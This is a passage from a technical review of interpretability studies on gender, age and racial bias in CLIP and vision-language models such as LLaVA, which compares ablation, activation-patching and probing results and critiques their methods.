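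The ranking could well have missed some relevant heads, because it never compares women with men in the same job. It uses the average over all pictures of an occupation, and the text vectors may contain stereotypes. If "woman" is close to "nurse" in CLIP's caption space, a head that detects scrubs could be mistaken for one that detects women. The ablation results partly answer this objection, since L23H4 must contribute something different for female and male doctors if removing it affects them so differently. As with a gender probe, that difference could still come from clothes. A test on doctors dressed alike would help rule this out.

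The gain in accuracy is weak evidence that gender was causing errors. It amounts to about 107 of 25,416 pictures, and *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) found that ablating selected heads can improve CLIP's performance on various tasks.

Finally, the study covers only what the last four layers add directly to the output. Earlier layers may detect the person's gender and pass that information to L23H4, where it influences the choice between "doctor" and "nurse". This matters for applying the result to LLaVA-1.5, which skips the encoder's last layer and therefore L23H4. LLaVA-1.5 also uses OpenAI's encoder, whose weights differ from those of Yasser and colleagues' model.

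### The age heads

For age, the same procedure selected L21H5, L22H4 and L23H4. Ablating them reduced the overall V only from 0.224 to 0.222, while ablating random heads raised it to 0.226, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The effect is tiny but distinguishable from that of random heads. Because L23H4 was in both the age and gender sets, ablating the age heads also lowered the gender V by 0.015, far more than it lowered the age V.

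Yasser and colleagues examined guards most closely because this occupation had the largest age gap. The model correctly classified 89.3 per cent of the young guards, 69.1 per cent of the middle group and 44.8 per cent of the older group. Ablating the three heads did not improve classification of the older guards, and V rose slightly, from 0.238 to 0.247. Yasser and colleagues suggest that CLIP encodes age more diffusely than gender.

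The older group contains only 29 people, and the model classified 13 of them correctly both before and after the ablation. This result makes a large improvement unlikely. Ablating the gender heads raised the share of correct answers for female doctors by about 16 points. If ablating the age heads had the same effect on older guards, and no picture changed for the worse, the probability of seeing no improvement in 29 pictures would be under 1 per cent. With a true improvement of 5 points, it would be about 23 per cent, so the test could easily miss an effect of that size.

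Even a reliable null result for these three heads would not show that age is diffuse, because the ranking may have picked the wrong heads, as Yasser and colleagues acknowledge. Their texts for the middle group include "Adult" and "Grown-up", which also describe most people over 65. Gandelsman and colleagues associate L22H4 with "Joyful toddlers" and "A picture of a baby", so it may help to separate small children from adults without distinguishing a 40-year-old guard from a 70-year-old one. A better test would find heads using pictures of younger and older people in the same job instead of words.

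Nurses would be another useful case, because the model classified 28.6 per cent of the older nurses as doctors but only 4.3 per cent of the young ones. An ablation that closed this gap would affect the same two occupations as ablating the gender heads, which would make age and gender easier to compare.

### Heads with consistent labels

In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) looked for heads tied to any concept, not just demographic ones. They obtained five TextSpan descriptions for each head in the last four layers of six CLIP models and used ChatGPT to name the concept the descriptions had in common. They then used three other language models to judge whether each description fitted that concept. A head's score, from 0 to 5, is the number of descriptions that all three models judged to fit.

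In the ViT-L-14 trained on LAION-2B, 33 per cent of these heads scored 5. Madasu and colleagues switched off all such heads by setting their attention weights to zero, then matched FairFace portraits with 104 occupations. They measured MaxSkew, which reflects how far the most over-represented group exceeds its expected share among the 900 best-matching faces. The last two columns show accuracy on CIFAR-100, a test of recognising objects and animals in small images.

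| Model | Race skew: before | after | Gender skew: before | after | Accuracy (%): before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 61.75 | 60.47 | 41.24 | 41.11 | 65.08 | 56.07 |
| ViT-B-32, DataComp | 49.20 | 48.32 | 21.35 | 20.97 | 54.95 | 53.14 |
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 64.61 | 55.55 | 40.19 | 38.21 | 68.22 | 51.70 |
| ViT-B-16, LAION | 59.21 | 56.72 | 43.55 | 43.11 | 76.92 | 65.55 |
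| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 59.28 | 59.75 | 34.70 | 32.23 | 78.28 | 75.66 |
| ViT-L-14, LAION | 61.92 | 55.59 | 43.02 | 39.17 | 83.37 | 80.07 |

Madasu and colleagues conclude that the heads most important to CLIP's performance also contribute most to its social biases. The evidence that these heads contribute most to bias is weak. Gender skew fell in all six models, but by less than one point in three of them, and race skew rose slightly in one. On a second set of images, SocialCounterFactuals, gender skew in OpenAI's ViT-B-16 rose from 0.81 to 2.03.

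Madasu and colleagues also didn't include a random control for skew, although they did for accuracy. A damaged model may match faces with occupations more haphazardly, which could make its rankings less skewed. Race skew fell most in OpenAI's ViT-B-16, which also lost the most accuracy, but damage doesn't explain the whole pattern. In the ViT-L-14 trained on LAION-2B, race skew fell by more than 6 points and accuracy by 3, while in OpenAI's ViT-B-32, race skew fell by only 1.3 points and accuracy by 9.

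Even with a control, the experiment would not locate race or gender in particular heads, because it switches off many heads at once. In OpenAI's ViT-B-16 it switched off ten, with labels such as "locations", "colors" and "animals". None of the labels mentioned gender or race. These heads may affect skew through the backgrounds or lighting of the portraits.

Madasu and colleagues list one head, L23H11, whose five descriptions all concern people, including "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man". In Gandelsman and colleagues' model, the list of descriptions for L23H11 starts with letters of the alphabet. A head's number therefore identifies it only within one trained model. To check Yasser and colleagues' result in another version of CLIP, a researcher would have to repeat the search rather than just ablate L23H4.

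### Race, emotion and social relations

Racial stereotypes in CLIP's output are better documented than where they arise inside the model. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, used CLIP to search a set of face images with prompts built from 374 words that could be harmful when associated with a particular group. For "terrorist", CLIP retrieved mostly pictures of Middle Eastern men. They found the same stereotypes in a large image-text dataset used to train CLIP models, which suggests that they came from the training data. The study doesn't show whether the stereotypes depend on a few attention heads, as the confusion of doctors with nurses partly does, or on many.

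Emotion is harder to study in CLIP because the standard models recognise it poorly. *Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations from Large-Scale Semantically Rich Captions* (2025) compared several encoders on DFEW, a set of film clips showing facial expressions. OpenAI's CLIP scored 22.08 and 21.30 on the two measures, while EmoCLIP, a version adapted to emotion, scored 36.76 and 46.27. If the final vector contains little usable information about an emotion, ablating the heads that write to it can't reveal much, so it would make more sense to start with the adapted model.

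TextSpan gives only hints. Gandelsman and colleagues' labels for L21H10 include "Playful winking facial expression" and "Joyful toddlers", but also "Close-up of a textured plastic". Their labels for L22H15 include both "Photograph revealing frustration" and "contemplative urban view". L21H10 is also one of Yasser and colleagues' four gender heads, so it may respond to several properties of faces.

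*Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides causal evidence about emotion in generative VLMs. It identified heads whose removal made responses to angry content much less emotionally appropriate. Restoring the same heads in neutral runs brought the emotion back, while intervening on random heads had little effect. The later heads in this pathway worked across all the emotions tested. Because these models generate text, the results don't establish how a CLIP-type encoder processes facial expressions.

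The evidence on social relations is even thinner. The five main descriptions for L20H4 include "Image with a trio of friends", but also "Image with a pair of subjects", "Image with five subjects" and "Image with a seven people". This head may respond to the number of people, whether or not they are friends. Comparing pictures of three friends with pictures of three strangers, in similar poses and places, would show whether its contribution differs. None of these studies of attention heads examined judgements such as whether a face looks trustworthy, which a similar comparison could test.

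## Where do gender cues act in models that answer questions about images?

Researchers disagree about whether gender bias in VLMs comes mainly from the image side or the language side. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (Weng, Gao and colleagues, 2024) attributed more of it to images, while *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the strongest effects in the language model. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that findings also often conflict in studies of language bias, the tendency of VLMs to follow words over visual evidence. For gender, much of the disagreement arises because the experiments changed different things.

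### Masking people in an object detector

Weng and colleagues studied GLIP, which detects objects rather than answering questions. It takes an image and a text list of possible objects, and draws boxes around the ones it detects. An image encoder and a text encoder process the two inputs, and a fusion encoder then exchanges information between them.

Weng and colleagues measured bias by comparing how often GLIP wrongly detected each object in pictures of men and in pictures of women, then adding up the absolute differences. GLIP wrongly detected furniture and pets more often in pictures of women, and vehicles more often in pictures of men. On MS COCO, the differences for 66 objects added up to 1.434, an average of about 2.2 percentage points per object. The table shows how this total changed when they masked the person's pixels or replaced "man" and "woman" in the text with "person".

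| Input | MS COCO | PASCAL-SENTENCE (20 objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.434 | 0.763 |
| Person masked | 0.967 (−32.6%) | 0.664 (−13.0%) |
| Neutral word in the text | 1.212 (−15.5%) | 0.720 (−5.6%) |

Causal mediation then showed how much of each effect passes through GLIP's attention heads. Setting the image encoder's heads to their values for the masked picture, while leaving the picture unchanged, produced about 53 per cent of the effect of masking. In the fusion encoder, the indirect effects on MS COCO were up to 0.260 for masking and 0.189 for the neutral word. Changing both inputs reduced bias more than changing either one, but by less than the sum of the two separate reductions.

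Weng and colleagues also tried a milder change. They averaged the image features with those of a face of the opposite gender, which lowered bias by 22.0 per cent on MS COCO and 9.0 per cent on PASCAL-SENTENCE. Averaging the text features with those of a gender-swapped text lowered it by 7.8 and 1.2 per cent, respectively.

These figures don't compare the image and the text on equal terms, because masking removes the person's clothes, posture and whatever they are holding, while the text edit removes only one word. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their simple text, a list of categories, probably affected the result. If GLIP received the same list with every picture, as is usual, it could not learn from the text which pictures showed women. The difference in its results for men and women would then have to come from the pictures, although the wording could make it larger or smaller.

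Two thirds of the measured bias on MS COCO also remained when no person was visible. Some of that may come from the settings. If more of the women were photographed in kitchens, GLIP would falsely detect more kitchen objects in pictures of women even if it could not recognise gender. Chance also contributes. When Weng and colleagues randomly split the pictures of men in half and compared the halves, they measured a bias of 0.278 on MS COCO and 0.341 on PASCAL-SENTENCE. The second figure is nearly half of the total for that data set, though the halves give noisier results because they are smaller than the full groups.

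### Changing a word in the question

Zhao and colleagues kept the picture the same and changed the question. For a picture of a female nurse, the original question is "Is there a female nurse in the photo? Answer yes or no." The reversed question replaces "female" with "male". The outcome is how strongly the model favours "yes", and the total effect is the outcome for the reversed question minus the outcome for the original one.

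To measure a layer's indirect effect, they ran the model on the reversed question and replaced the layer's activations with a mixture:

mixture = 0.4 × original activations + 0.6 × reversed activations

The main results use 500 pictures from each of FACET and MS COCO for each model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B on FACET, the total effect was −0.1155 and the indirect effect at language layer 31, the last one, was −0.0755. The layer's share is therefore

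0.0755 / 0.1155 ≈ 65 per cent

The table gives the shares for four models on FACET, calculated in the same way. Layer numbers start from 0.

| Model | Total effect | Language layer 0 | Language layer 16 | Language layer 31 | Image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −0.1155 | 33% | 59% | 65% | 34–35% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | −0.1735 | 77% | 95% | 96% | 44% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | −0.1207 | 11% | 39% | 50% | 0% |
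| InternVL3.5-8B | −4.94 | 1% | 6% | 13% | not reported |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the output is most sensitive to the language layers and that the architecture affects how this sensitivity is distributed. The difference between the language layers and the image encoder is much smaller on MS COCO. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the language layers had shares of 24 to 28 per cent on that dataset, and the image encoder had 23 to 24 per cent.

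An unbiased model can have a negative total effect. If the nurse is visibly a woman, the model should accept "female nurse" and reject "male nurse", so a perfect model would have a total effect of −1 in probability. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave "yes" an average probability of 0.402 when the gender word was wrong, so it often failed to reject the wrong word. The experiment traces how the model compares a gender word with a picture, but it does not test whether the model associates nurses with women.

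The choice of cue also favours the language layers, because both runs use the same picture and differ only in the wording of the question.

The increase with depth is also hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues describe replacing a layer's activations at every token. If these activations are the layer's complete output, replacing them entirely would make the rest of the run identical to the original run, and every language layer would have a share of 100 per cent. The differences in the table would then show only how later layers respond to a 40:60 mixture. However, Zhao and colleagues also found that changing the proportions of the mixture had little effect in early layers. That would fit a swap at the last token alone, where the share must rise from 0 per cent at the input to 100 per cent at the end, whatever the question is about.

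With a last-token swap, the layers where the effect grows are the informative part. In a separate run on 100 FACET pictures, the indirect effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B doubled from −0.040 at layer 4 to −0.080 at layer 9, then stayed between −0.070 and −0.075 from layer 16 onwards. On MS COCO, it strengthened only from −0.085 to −0.100 over the whole network.

### An effect in an encoder that never receives the question

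LLaVA's image encoder doesn't receive the question, so its activations are the same whether the question says "female nurse" or "male nurse", and mixing activations from the two runs changes nothing. The indirect effect of every encoder layer must therefore be zero, apart from tiny numerical errors.

Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report an effect of about −0.04 for LLaVA-1.5-7B at every encoder layer they list in their main results. The 95 per cent interval for the first layer is −0.047 to −0.031, so chance differences between pictures are unlikely to explain it. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the encoder's share reaches 78 per cent. The encoder's last layer shows a similar effect, but LLaVA-1.5 takes its image tokens from the layer before it, so changing the last layer should not affect the answer even if the two runs used different pictures.

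Zhao and colleagues report zero effect for the first and last encoder layers in one of their checks, and they suggest that the relevant signals are concentrated in the middle of the encoder. But their other analyses show effects of the usual size in those layers, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The table lists their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on FACET, where the total effect was always about −0.115.

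| Analysis | Language layer 0 | Language layer 16 | Image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | −0.038 | −0.069 | −0.039 to −0.040 |
| Layer-by-layer results | −0.040 | −0.070 | −0.030 to −0.040 |
| Comparison of sampling densities | −0.075 | −0.120 | −0.035 |
| Comparison of ways to summarise activations | 0.000 | −0.111 | 0 |
| Comparison of estimators | −0.040 | −0.070 | −0.035 |

One possible cause is that the code scores ordinary runs differently from runs with a replacement. That could add a constant to every layer's effect, including the language layers. If the constant is −0.039, language layer 31's share falls from 65 to 32 per cent, and layer 0 has no effect.

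InstructBLIP's image encoder doesn't receive the question either, so we would expect zero encoder effects with any connector, not only with the Q-Former, to which Zhao and colleagues attribute the model's near-zero effects. The LLaVA models' results do need explaining, including the "elevated" encoder effect in LLaVA-NeXT. Until someone finds the cause, these figures are not evidence that the image encoder processes the gender cue, or that one architecture moves this processing into the encoder.

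### Probabilities, logits and an indirect effect of zero

The total effects for LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3.5 may also be in different units. Zhao and colleagues label the effects in their main results as logit differences, but those for LLaVA seem to be differences in probability. LLaVA's total effect is −0.1155 in the main results, while their comparison of outcome measures gives −0.115 in probability and −0.89 in logit difference. InternVL3.5's total effect of −4.94 can't be a difference in probability, because two probabilities differ by at most 1. The difference in units may be the main reason its effect looks so much larger than LLaVA's.

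The last language layer allows another check, because only a normalisation and a multiplication by the output matrix follow it. Zhao and colleagues report that the mixed activations point in almost the same direction as the unmixed ones, so the normalisation should make little difference. A mixture with 40 per cent of the original activations should therefore recover close to 40 per cent of a logit difference, but the published share in LLaVA-1.5-7B is 65 per cent.

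Zhao and colleagues prefer logits because probabilities can saturate. When they used probabilities, the mixture pushed the probability of "yes" close to zero whichever layer they changed, so the measured effect was 0.37 at every layer. With logits, the effects ranged from −2.58 to −3.00 in the language layers and were about −2.51 in the image encoder.

These logit results do separate the layers, but they are about three times as large as the total effect and have the opposite sign to the probability results. The encoder's effect, which should be zero, is 84 per cent of the largest effect in any language layer. Neither set of figures matches the main results.

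Zhao and colleagues also estimated what they call the natural indirect effect, without replacing any activations. They reduced the activations at the last token to one number, their component along the direction in which they vary most (the first principal component), and tested statistically whether this number carries some of the gender word's effect on the answer. All the estimates were close to zero. They conclude that the model can represent gender information without using it spontaneously.

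That conclusion doesn't follow. The answer depends on the question only through the last layer's activations, so the whole effect of changing the word must pass through them. A natural indirect effect of zero at that layer would mean that changing the word had no effect on the answer. The likely explanation is that the single number misses the difference. Its distribution was practically the same for both questions, so it probably reflects larger differences between pictures and occupations. (Confusingly, the columns for the natural indirect effect in the main results mostly repeat the non-zero effects of the replacements.)

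### Questions without an occupation

Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that mention skin tone or hair, with and without an occupation. They report that InstructBLIP's pattern reverses when the occupation is missing, and the image encoder then matters more than the language model. The table gives the strongest effect in each of these two components.

| Attributes in the question | Total effect | Language layers | Image encoder |
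|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, occupation | −0.311 | −0.274 | −0.032 |
| Gender, skin | −0.105 | −0.153 | −0.158 |
| Gender, hair colour | −0.121 | −0.105 | −0.058 |
| Gender, hair type | −0.279 | −0.216 | −0.179 |
| Skin, hair colour, hair type | −0.042 | −0.263 | −0.274 |

Only two of the four questions without an occupation show a reversal, with differences of about 0.005 and 0.011. All the effects in this analysis are multiples of 1/190, which suggests that each is the fraction of 190 answers that changed. If so, the reversals amount to one answer and two answers.

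The missing occupation does not explain the larger encoder effect either. The effect was already −0.163 when the question included both an occupation and skin tone. In the bottom row, the encoder effect is more than six times the total effect. All of these encoder effects should be zero anyway.

InstructBLIP's Q-Former receives the question, so copying its output vectors from one run to the other would test whether the gender word changes what the model extracts from the picture. Such a change is plausible, given how much the wording affected Yu and Lee's probes and Wang and Xu's steering experiments. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the language layers had the larger effects for all seven combinations of attributes that Zhao and colleagues tried.

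### Image patches that support an answer

In *Interpreting Social Bias in LVLMs via Information Flow Analysis*, Ji, Jia and colleagues (2025) asked models questions that don't mention gender, such as "Is there a nurse in the image?" These questions are closer to the problem of stereotypes, because any effect of gender has to come from the picture. They cropped FACET photographs to show one person each and tested LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT), both in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

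The method has three steps:

1. Use gradients in the middle layers (10 to 12, or 10 to 14 in the larger models) to estimate how much each image token contributes to the answer.
2. Keep only the tokens whose contribution exceeds a threshold.
3. Ask about the person's gender twice, once with all the image tokens and once with only the ones that remain.

If the model can still recognise the person's gender from the remaining tokens, those tokens carry gender information and the picture gets a low fairness score. Scores are meant to range from −1 to 1. Asking about the opposite gender as well helps identify cases where the model would answer "yes" to anything.

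Ji and colleagues then compared men and women in the same occupation. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy for nurses was 10.0 points lower for men than for women, and the fairness score was 0.150 lower. For referees, accuracy was 12.3 points higher for men, and the fairness score was 0.132 higher. They examined the 12 occupations with the largest gender gaps in each of four models, and in all 48 cases the gender with the lower accuracy also had the lower fairness score. They infer that the models rely more on gendered parts of the picture, such as the face, when judging the group they recognise less well.

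The two differences agree in sign but much less in size. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, machinists had an accuracy gap of 23.5 points but a difference in fairness score of only 0.007. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that some image tokens carry both neutral and sensitive information. This is likely, since Neo and colleagues found that information about an object extends to neighbouring tokens.

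Another explanation for the agreement is that the method looks for tokens that support whatever answer the model gave. If the model answers "no" for more of the male nurses, tokens that support "no" make up more of the male group's results. The lower score might then reflect the errors without explaining them. Comparing only correctly recognised men and women would test this. Keeping the same number of tokens for each picture would also help, because more tokens can carry more information about gender.

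Even then, the result would show only which tokens the gradients pick out. To test whether a male nurse's face causes the model to answer "no", a researcher would have to replace the tokens that cover the face, as Neo and colleagues did for objects.

Ji and colleagues also looked for bias in the text representations. "Nurse", "dancer" and "cheerleader" were closer to "female", while "boatman", "electrician" and "referee" were closer to "male". The language model therefore seems to have its own associations between gender and occupation. Ji and colleagues don't show how much these associations affect an answer when the person is clearly visible.

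### Training one side at a time

In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) changed weights instead of activations in CLIP and in PaliGemma2, a generative VLM. They trained one side of each model to reduce bias while keeping the other side frozen, and treated the side whose training reduced the gender gap more as the main source of bias.

For training, they used portraits of celebrities with captions about fringes, beards, smiles, glasses and age, and chose examples that went against gender stereotypes. They tested the models on VisoGender, which measures how well a model matches pronouns to people shown at work. The gender gap is the difference in accuracy between images of men and images of women. In the table, accuracy is the average for the two groups.

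| Model | Trained part | One person: accuracy | Gap | Two people: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| CLIP | Text | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| CLIP | Vision | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| PaliGemma2 | None | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| PaliGemma2 | Text | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| PaliGemma2 | Vision | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

Kavuri and colleagues conclude that bias lies more in the vision encoder in CLIP and more in the text part in PaliGemma2. But training PaliGemma2's vision encoder also nearly eliminated the accuracy gap between women and men for pictures of one person. Accuracy fell for both groups, from 79 to 42 per cent for women and from 46 to 39 per cent for men, so the small remaining gap does not by itself show that the training removed a bias.

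They obtained mixed results for CLIP with another method, which fine-tunes the model on stereotypical examples and then subtracts part of the resulting change in weights. For pictures of two people, applying the method to the text side left a smaller gap than applying it to the vision side (0.08 against 0.33), but accuracy with the text-side change was only 6 per cent.

The amount of improvement also depends on how much the language and vision sides can each learn. Kavuri and colleagues suggest this, noting that PaliGemma2's text part has 2.5 billion parameters and its vision encoder 0.5 billion. Training the language side might work best even when the bias comes from the vision encoder, because a large language model could learn to compensate for it.

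A similar problem affects another study from Zhao's university. In *ViD*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) attribute errors such as calling a female guard a man to language priors, meaning associations the language model learned from text. They changed attention inside VLMs to send more information from the picture to the words, and report that LLaVA's score on MS COCO rose from 0.67 to 0.998. They treat a score near 1 as low bias, but their formula gives 0 for the correct gender and 1 for the wrong one. Even if the higher score is an improvement, it could mean that the model had relied on language priors because too little visual information reached the words.

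### Evidence on race

No published study seems to have swapped activations in a generative VLM between pictures that differ only in a person's race. The closest evidence concerns opinions about racial groups. *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"* (Lan, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) asked VLMs questions such as which gender or race was more likely to be good at a job or to commit crimes. The models could choose a group or an answer such as "equal". Some prompts included no picture, and the others included one or two pictures for reference only.

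Lan and colleagues report that fairness was highest in intermediate layers and fluctuated in the last ten. This may show where a preference for the answer "equal" weakens, but not where the race of a person in a photograph affects the answer to an ordinary question, since the model could have answered without using the photograph.

Other studies cover parts of the problem. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) reports neurons associated with gender, age and seven racial groups in the image encoders of LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2-8B. An intervention could target these neurons, but counting them doesn't show how they affect an answer. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) used activation patching on Llama 3 8B, a text-only model, to test whether it processed "black" and "white" as races or as colours. That ambiguity comes from the words, so the result doesn't apply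 directly to photographs of people.

Ji and colleagues applied their analysis to skin tone and found the same agreement in sign as for gender. Their text measure is less informative. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, all 12 occupations they list, including judges, waiters and farmers, were most strongly associated with "dark" and, on the age scale, with "young". This probably reflects the words "dark" and "young" more than the occupations.

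### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The experiments differ in several respects at once.

| Study | Cue | Outcome | Unit | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Person in the picture, or a word | False detections of objects | Module, and layers within it | Image side |
| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | Gender word in the question | Preference for "yes" | Layer | Language side |
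| Ji and colleagues | Gender of the person shown | Accuracy on occupations | Image token | Not compared |
| Kavuri and colleagues | Gender of the person shown | Accuracy on pronouns | Weights of one side | Vision in CLIP, text in PaliGemma2 |

The choice of gender cue explains most of the conflict between Weng and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues. Suppose a researcher asks LLaVA "Is there a nurse in the photo?" about a picture of a woman, and then about an edited version that replaces her with a man in the same scrubs. Copying the image encoder's entire output from one run to the other amounts to swapping the pictures, so it recovers 100 per cent of the effect. If the researcher instead keeps the picture and changes a gender word in the question, the same copy recovers 0 per cent. Both results follow from the design of the experiment, so neither shows where the model stores an association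 between nurses and women.

The outcome measured matters because these studies test different behaviour. An association between women and handbags can lead GLIP to detect a handbag that isn't there. When LLaVA accepts "male nurse" for a woman, it may simply have failed to compare the word with the picture. There is no reason to expect these errors to depend on the same components. Zhao and colleagues' results also show that switching between probabilities and logits can change the size and sign of an effect.

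The difference between modules and layers matters less here than it might seem, because both interventions include the contributions of earlier layers. Weng and colleagues replaced the attention heads in a layer and in all earlier layers. A layer's output in Zhao and colleagues' experiment contains everything that earlier layers added to the residual stream. Yasser and colleagues' experiment differs more, because they changed single attention heads in CLIP.

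Architecture restricts where a cue can act. A word in the question can affect the Q-Former in InstructBLIP and the image features in GLIP's fusion encoder, but in LLaVA it acts only in the language model. The evidence for other differences between architectures is weak. The largest contrast in Zhao and colleagues' results depends on encoder effects that should be zero, and Kavuri and colleagues' models differ in size and training as well as design. A better comparison would give LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP the same edited pictures and questions about occupations, then measure at which layer the person's apparent gender begins to affect the last token.

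## Can a model encode a gender association that its answers do not show?

A model might associate florists with women and still answer "male" when someone asks about a florist whose face is hidden. An audit of the answers alone would miss this association. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) found similarly hidden associations in word embeddings, which are fixed vectors for words. Two methods for removing gender bias from these vectors worked well by their own definitions of bias, but Gonen and Goldberg could still recover the bias from the distances between supposedly neutral words. For example, "nurse" might be as close to "he" as to "she" but still be close to other words that people associate with women.

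Marin-Llobet and colleagues report a similar gap in VLMs when a person's gender is not visible. They also claim, on much weaker evidence, that the late layers suppress female associations in particular.

### Guessing the gender of a faceless figure

Marin-Llobet and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations, with 60 pictures for each. A human annotator discarded any that showed signs of gender. The researchers gave the remaining pictures to four VLMs with two prompts. One asked the model to describe what the person was doing, and the other was a forced-choice question, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?"

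The two Qwen models and InternVL2.5 almost never mentioned gender in their descriptions, but the forced choice produced very different results. The table shows the percentage of "female" answers for nine of the occupations, beside the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States.

| Occupation | Women in the job | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-v1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
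| Firefighter | 5.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot | 7.0 | 37 | 42 | 12 | 12 |
| Florist | 66.0 | 15 | 17 | 12 | 18 |
| Cleaner | 86.4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nurse | 87.3 | 67 | 65 | 42 | 53 |
| Hairdresser | 92.0 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 8 |
| Babysitter | 93.2 | 28 | 28 | 3 | 17 |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1 | 60 | 53 | 27 | 47 |
| Makeup artist | 98.0 | 88 | 80 | 60 | 88 |

The models called hairdressers male in 88 to 97 per cent of the pictures. They never made the opposite error of answering mostly "female" for a job that mostly men do.

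LLaVA's descriptions sometimes mentioned gender too. They identified 80 per cent of the delivery drivers as men, but 27 per cent of the hairdressers as women and only 8 per cent as men. When LLaVA was required to choose a gender, it labelled 97 per cent of the same hairdressers male. A female association with hairdressing therefore seems to show in LLaVA's descriptions but not in its forced-choice answers.

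The forced-choice question may favour "male" because it mentions that option first. Suppose the wording adds 2 to the logit of "male" whatever the picture shows. If a picture of a florist adds 1 to the logit of "female", the model still answers "male". If a picture of a makeup artist adds 3, it answers "female". The association with florists would then have its full effect on the logits without changing the answer. Reversing the order of the options and reporting logit differences would test this. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also asked the question without a picture, which would help measure this preference, but they give no figures for that condition.

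### Comparing image tokens with gendered words

To measure what the models encode, Marin-Llobet and colleagues developed the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS). They collected vectors for male words such as "father" and "he" and female words such as "mother" and "she". For image token t at layer ℓ, the score is

LALS(t, ℓ) = (1/k) Σ gᵢ

where the sum runs over the k gendered words closest to the token by cosine similarity, and gᵢ is +1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. They used k = 20, so a token with 13 female and 7 male neighbours scores (13 − 7)/20 = 0.3. A picture's score is the average over the 5 per cent of its tokens with the largest scores in either direction.

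Selecting the strongest tokens magnifies small differences. If token scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the picture's score will be about 0.26. The picture's score is therefore a poor measure of a typical token's score.

Several checks suggest that the score responds to gender. In a picture of a kitchen, it was close to zero until the researchers added a man or a woman, and then it changed mainly at that person's position. The score averaged 0.001 across ten pictures without people. Randomly reassigning the labels "male" and "female" among the words reduced the signal by 98 per cent. The score also correlated moderately with the output of a supervised probe on the ambiguous pictures (r = 0.52).

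Shuffling the labels cannot show that the score measures gender alone. The female list includes "mother" and "pregnant", so a picture of a babysitter might score as female because it shows a baby. A list of only first names would largely avoid this problem. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compiled one but do not report separate scores for it.

The researchers also changed the colour of one item of clothing and kept the rest of the picture, including pose and setting, the same. In Qwen2-VL, a pink hat roughly halved the male score of construction workers, and nurses in pink scrubs had more than twice the female score of nurses in blue ones. This is good evidence that clothing colour affects the score. The researchers do not report whether it also changed the forced-choice answers.

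### What the score takes from LatentLens

LALS builds on *LatentLens*, in which Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) looked for words that describe individual image tokens. They ran about three million captions through a language model, stored the words' vectors at eight layers, and found the stored vectors closest to each image token. They then used GPT-5 to check whether any of the five closest words fitted the picture. Across 15 VLMs, at least one did for 68 per cent of tokens, compared with 24 per cent for the logit lens. For two widely used models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, LatentLens reached between 55 and 62 per cent.

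LatentLens can describe a patch of wall as "wall" because it draws on millions of captions. LALS compares the same patch only with gendered words, so it always places the patch somewhere between male and female.

The choice of layer for the word vectors also matters. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens entering the language model were already closest to word vectors from its middle layers, often layers 8 to 16. When they compared tokens with the model's input embeddings instead, fewer than 20 per cent were interpretable in their Qwen2-based models. Marin-Llobet and colleagues do not say which layer their word vectors come from, and they acknowledge that they have not tested how much their layer profiles depend on the LatentLens step. If the word vectors stay the same while the image tokens change from layer to layer, a falling score might partly mean that the comparison has become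 less suitable.

Krojer and colleagues did not study whether the words they found affect a model's answers, and LALS alone does not show this either.

### Three profiles across the layers

Marin-Llobet and colleagues next computed LALS throughout each language model, using 25 pictures per occupation. They grouped the occupations by the sign of the score in the middle layers and by the majority forced-choice answer, pooled across the four models.

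| Profile | Examples | Score in the middle layers | Score in the last layers | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male throughout | Firefighter, construction worker, cleaner | Male | Usually more strongly male | Male |
| Female throughout | Nurse, makeup artist | Female, peaking at 50–80% of the normalised scale | Weaker but still female | Female |
| Divergent | Florist, hairdresser, preschool teacher | Female, at about 25–40% | Close to zero, sometimes male | Male |

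The boundary between the last two profiles is less sharp than the table suggests. Averaged over the models, 57 per cent of the answers for nurses were "female", compared with 47 per cent for preschool teachers. In Qwen2-VL alone, most of the answers for preschool teachers were "female", so the model's answers matched its encoding.

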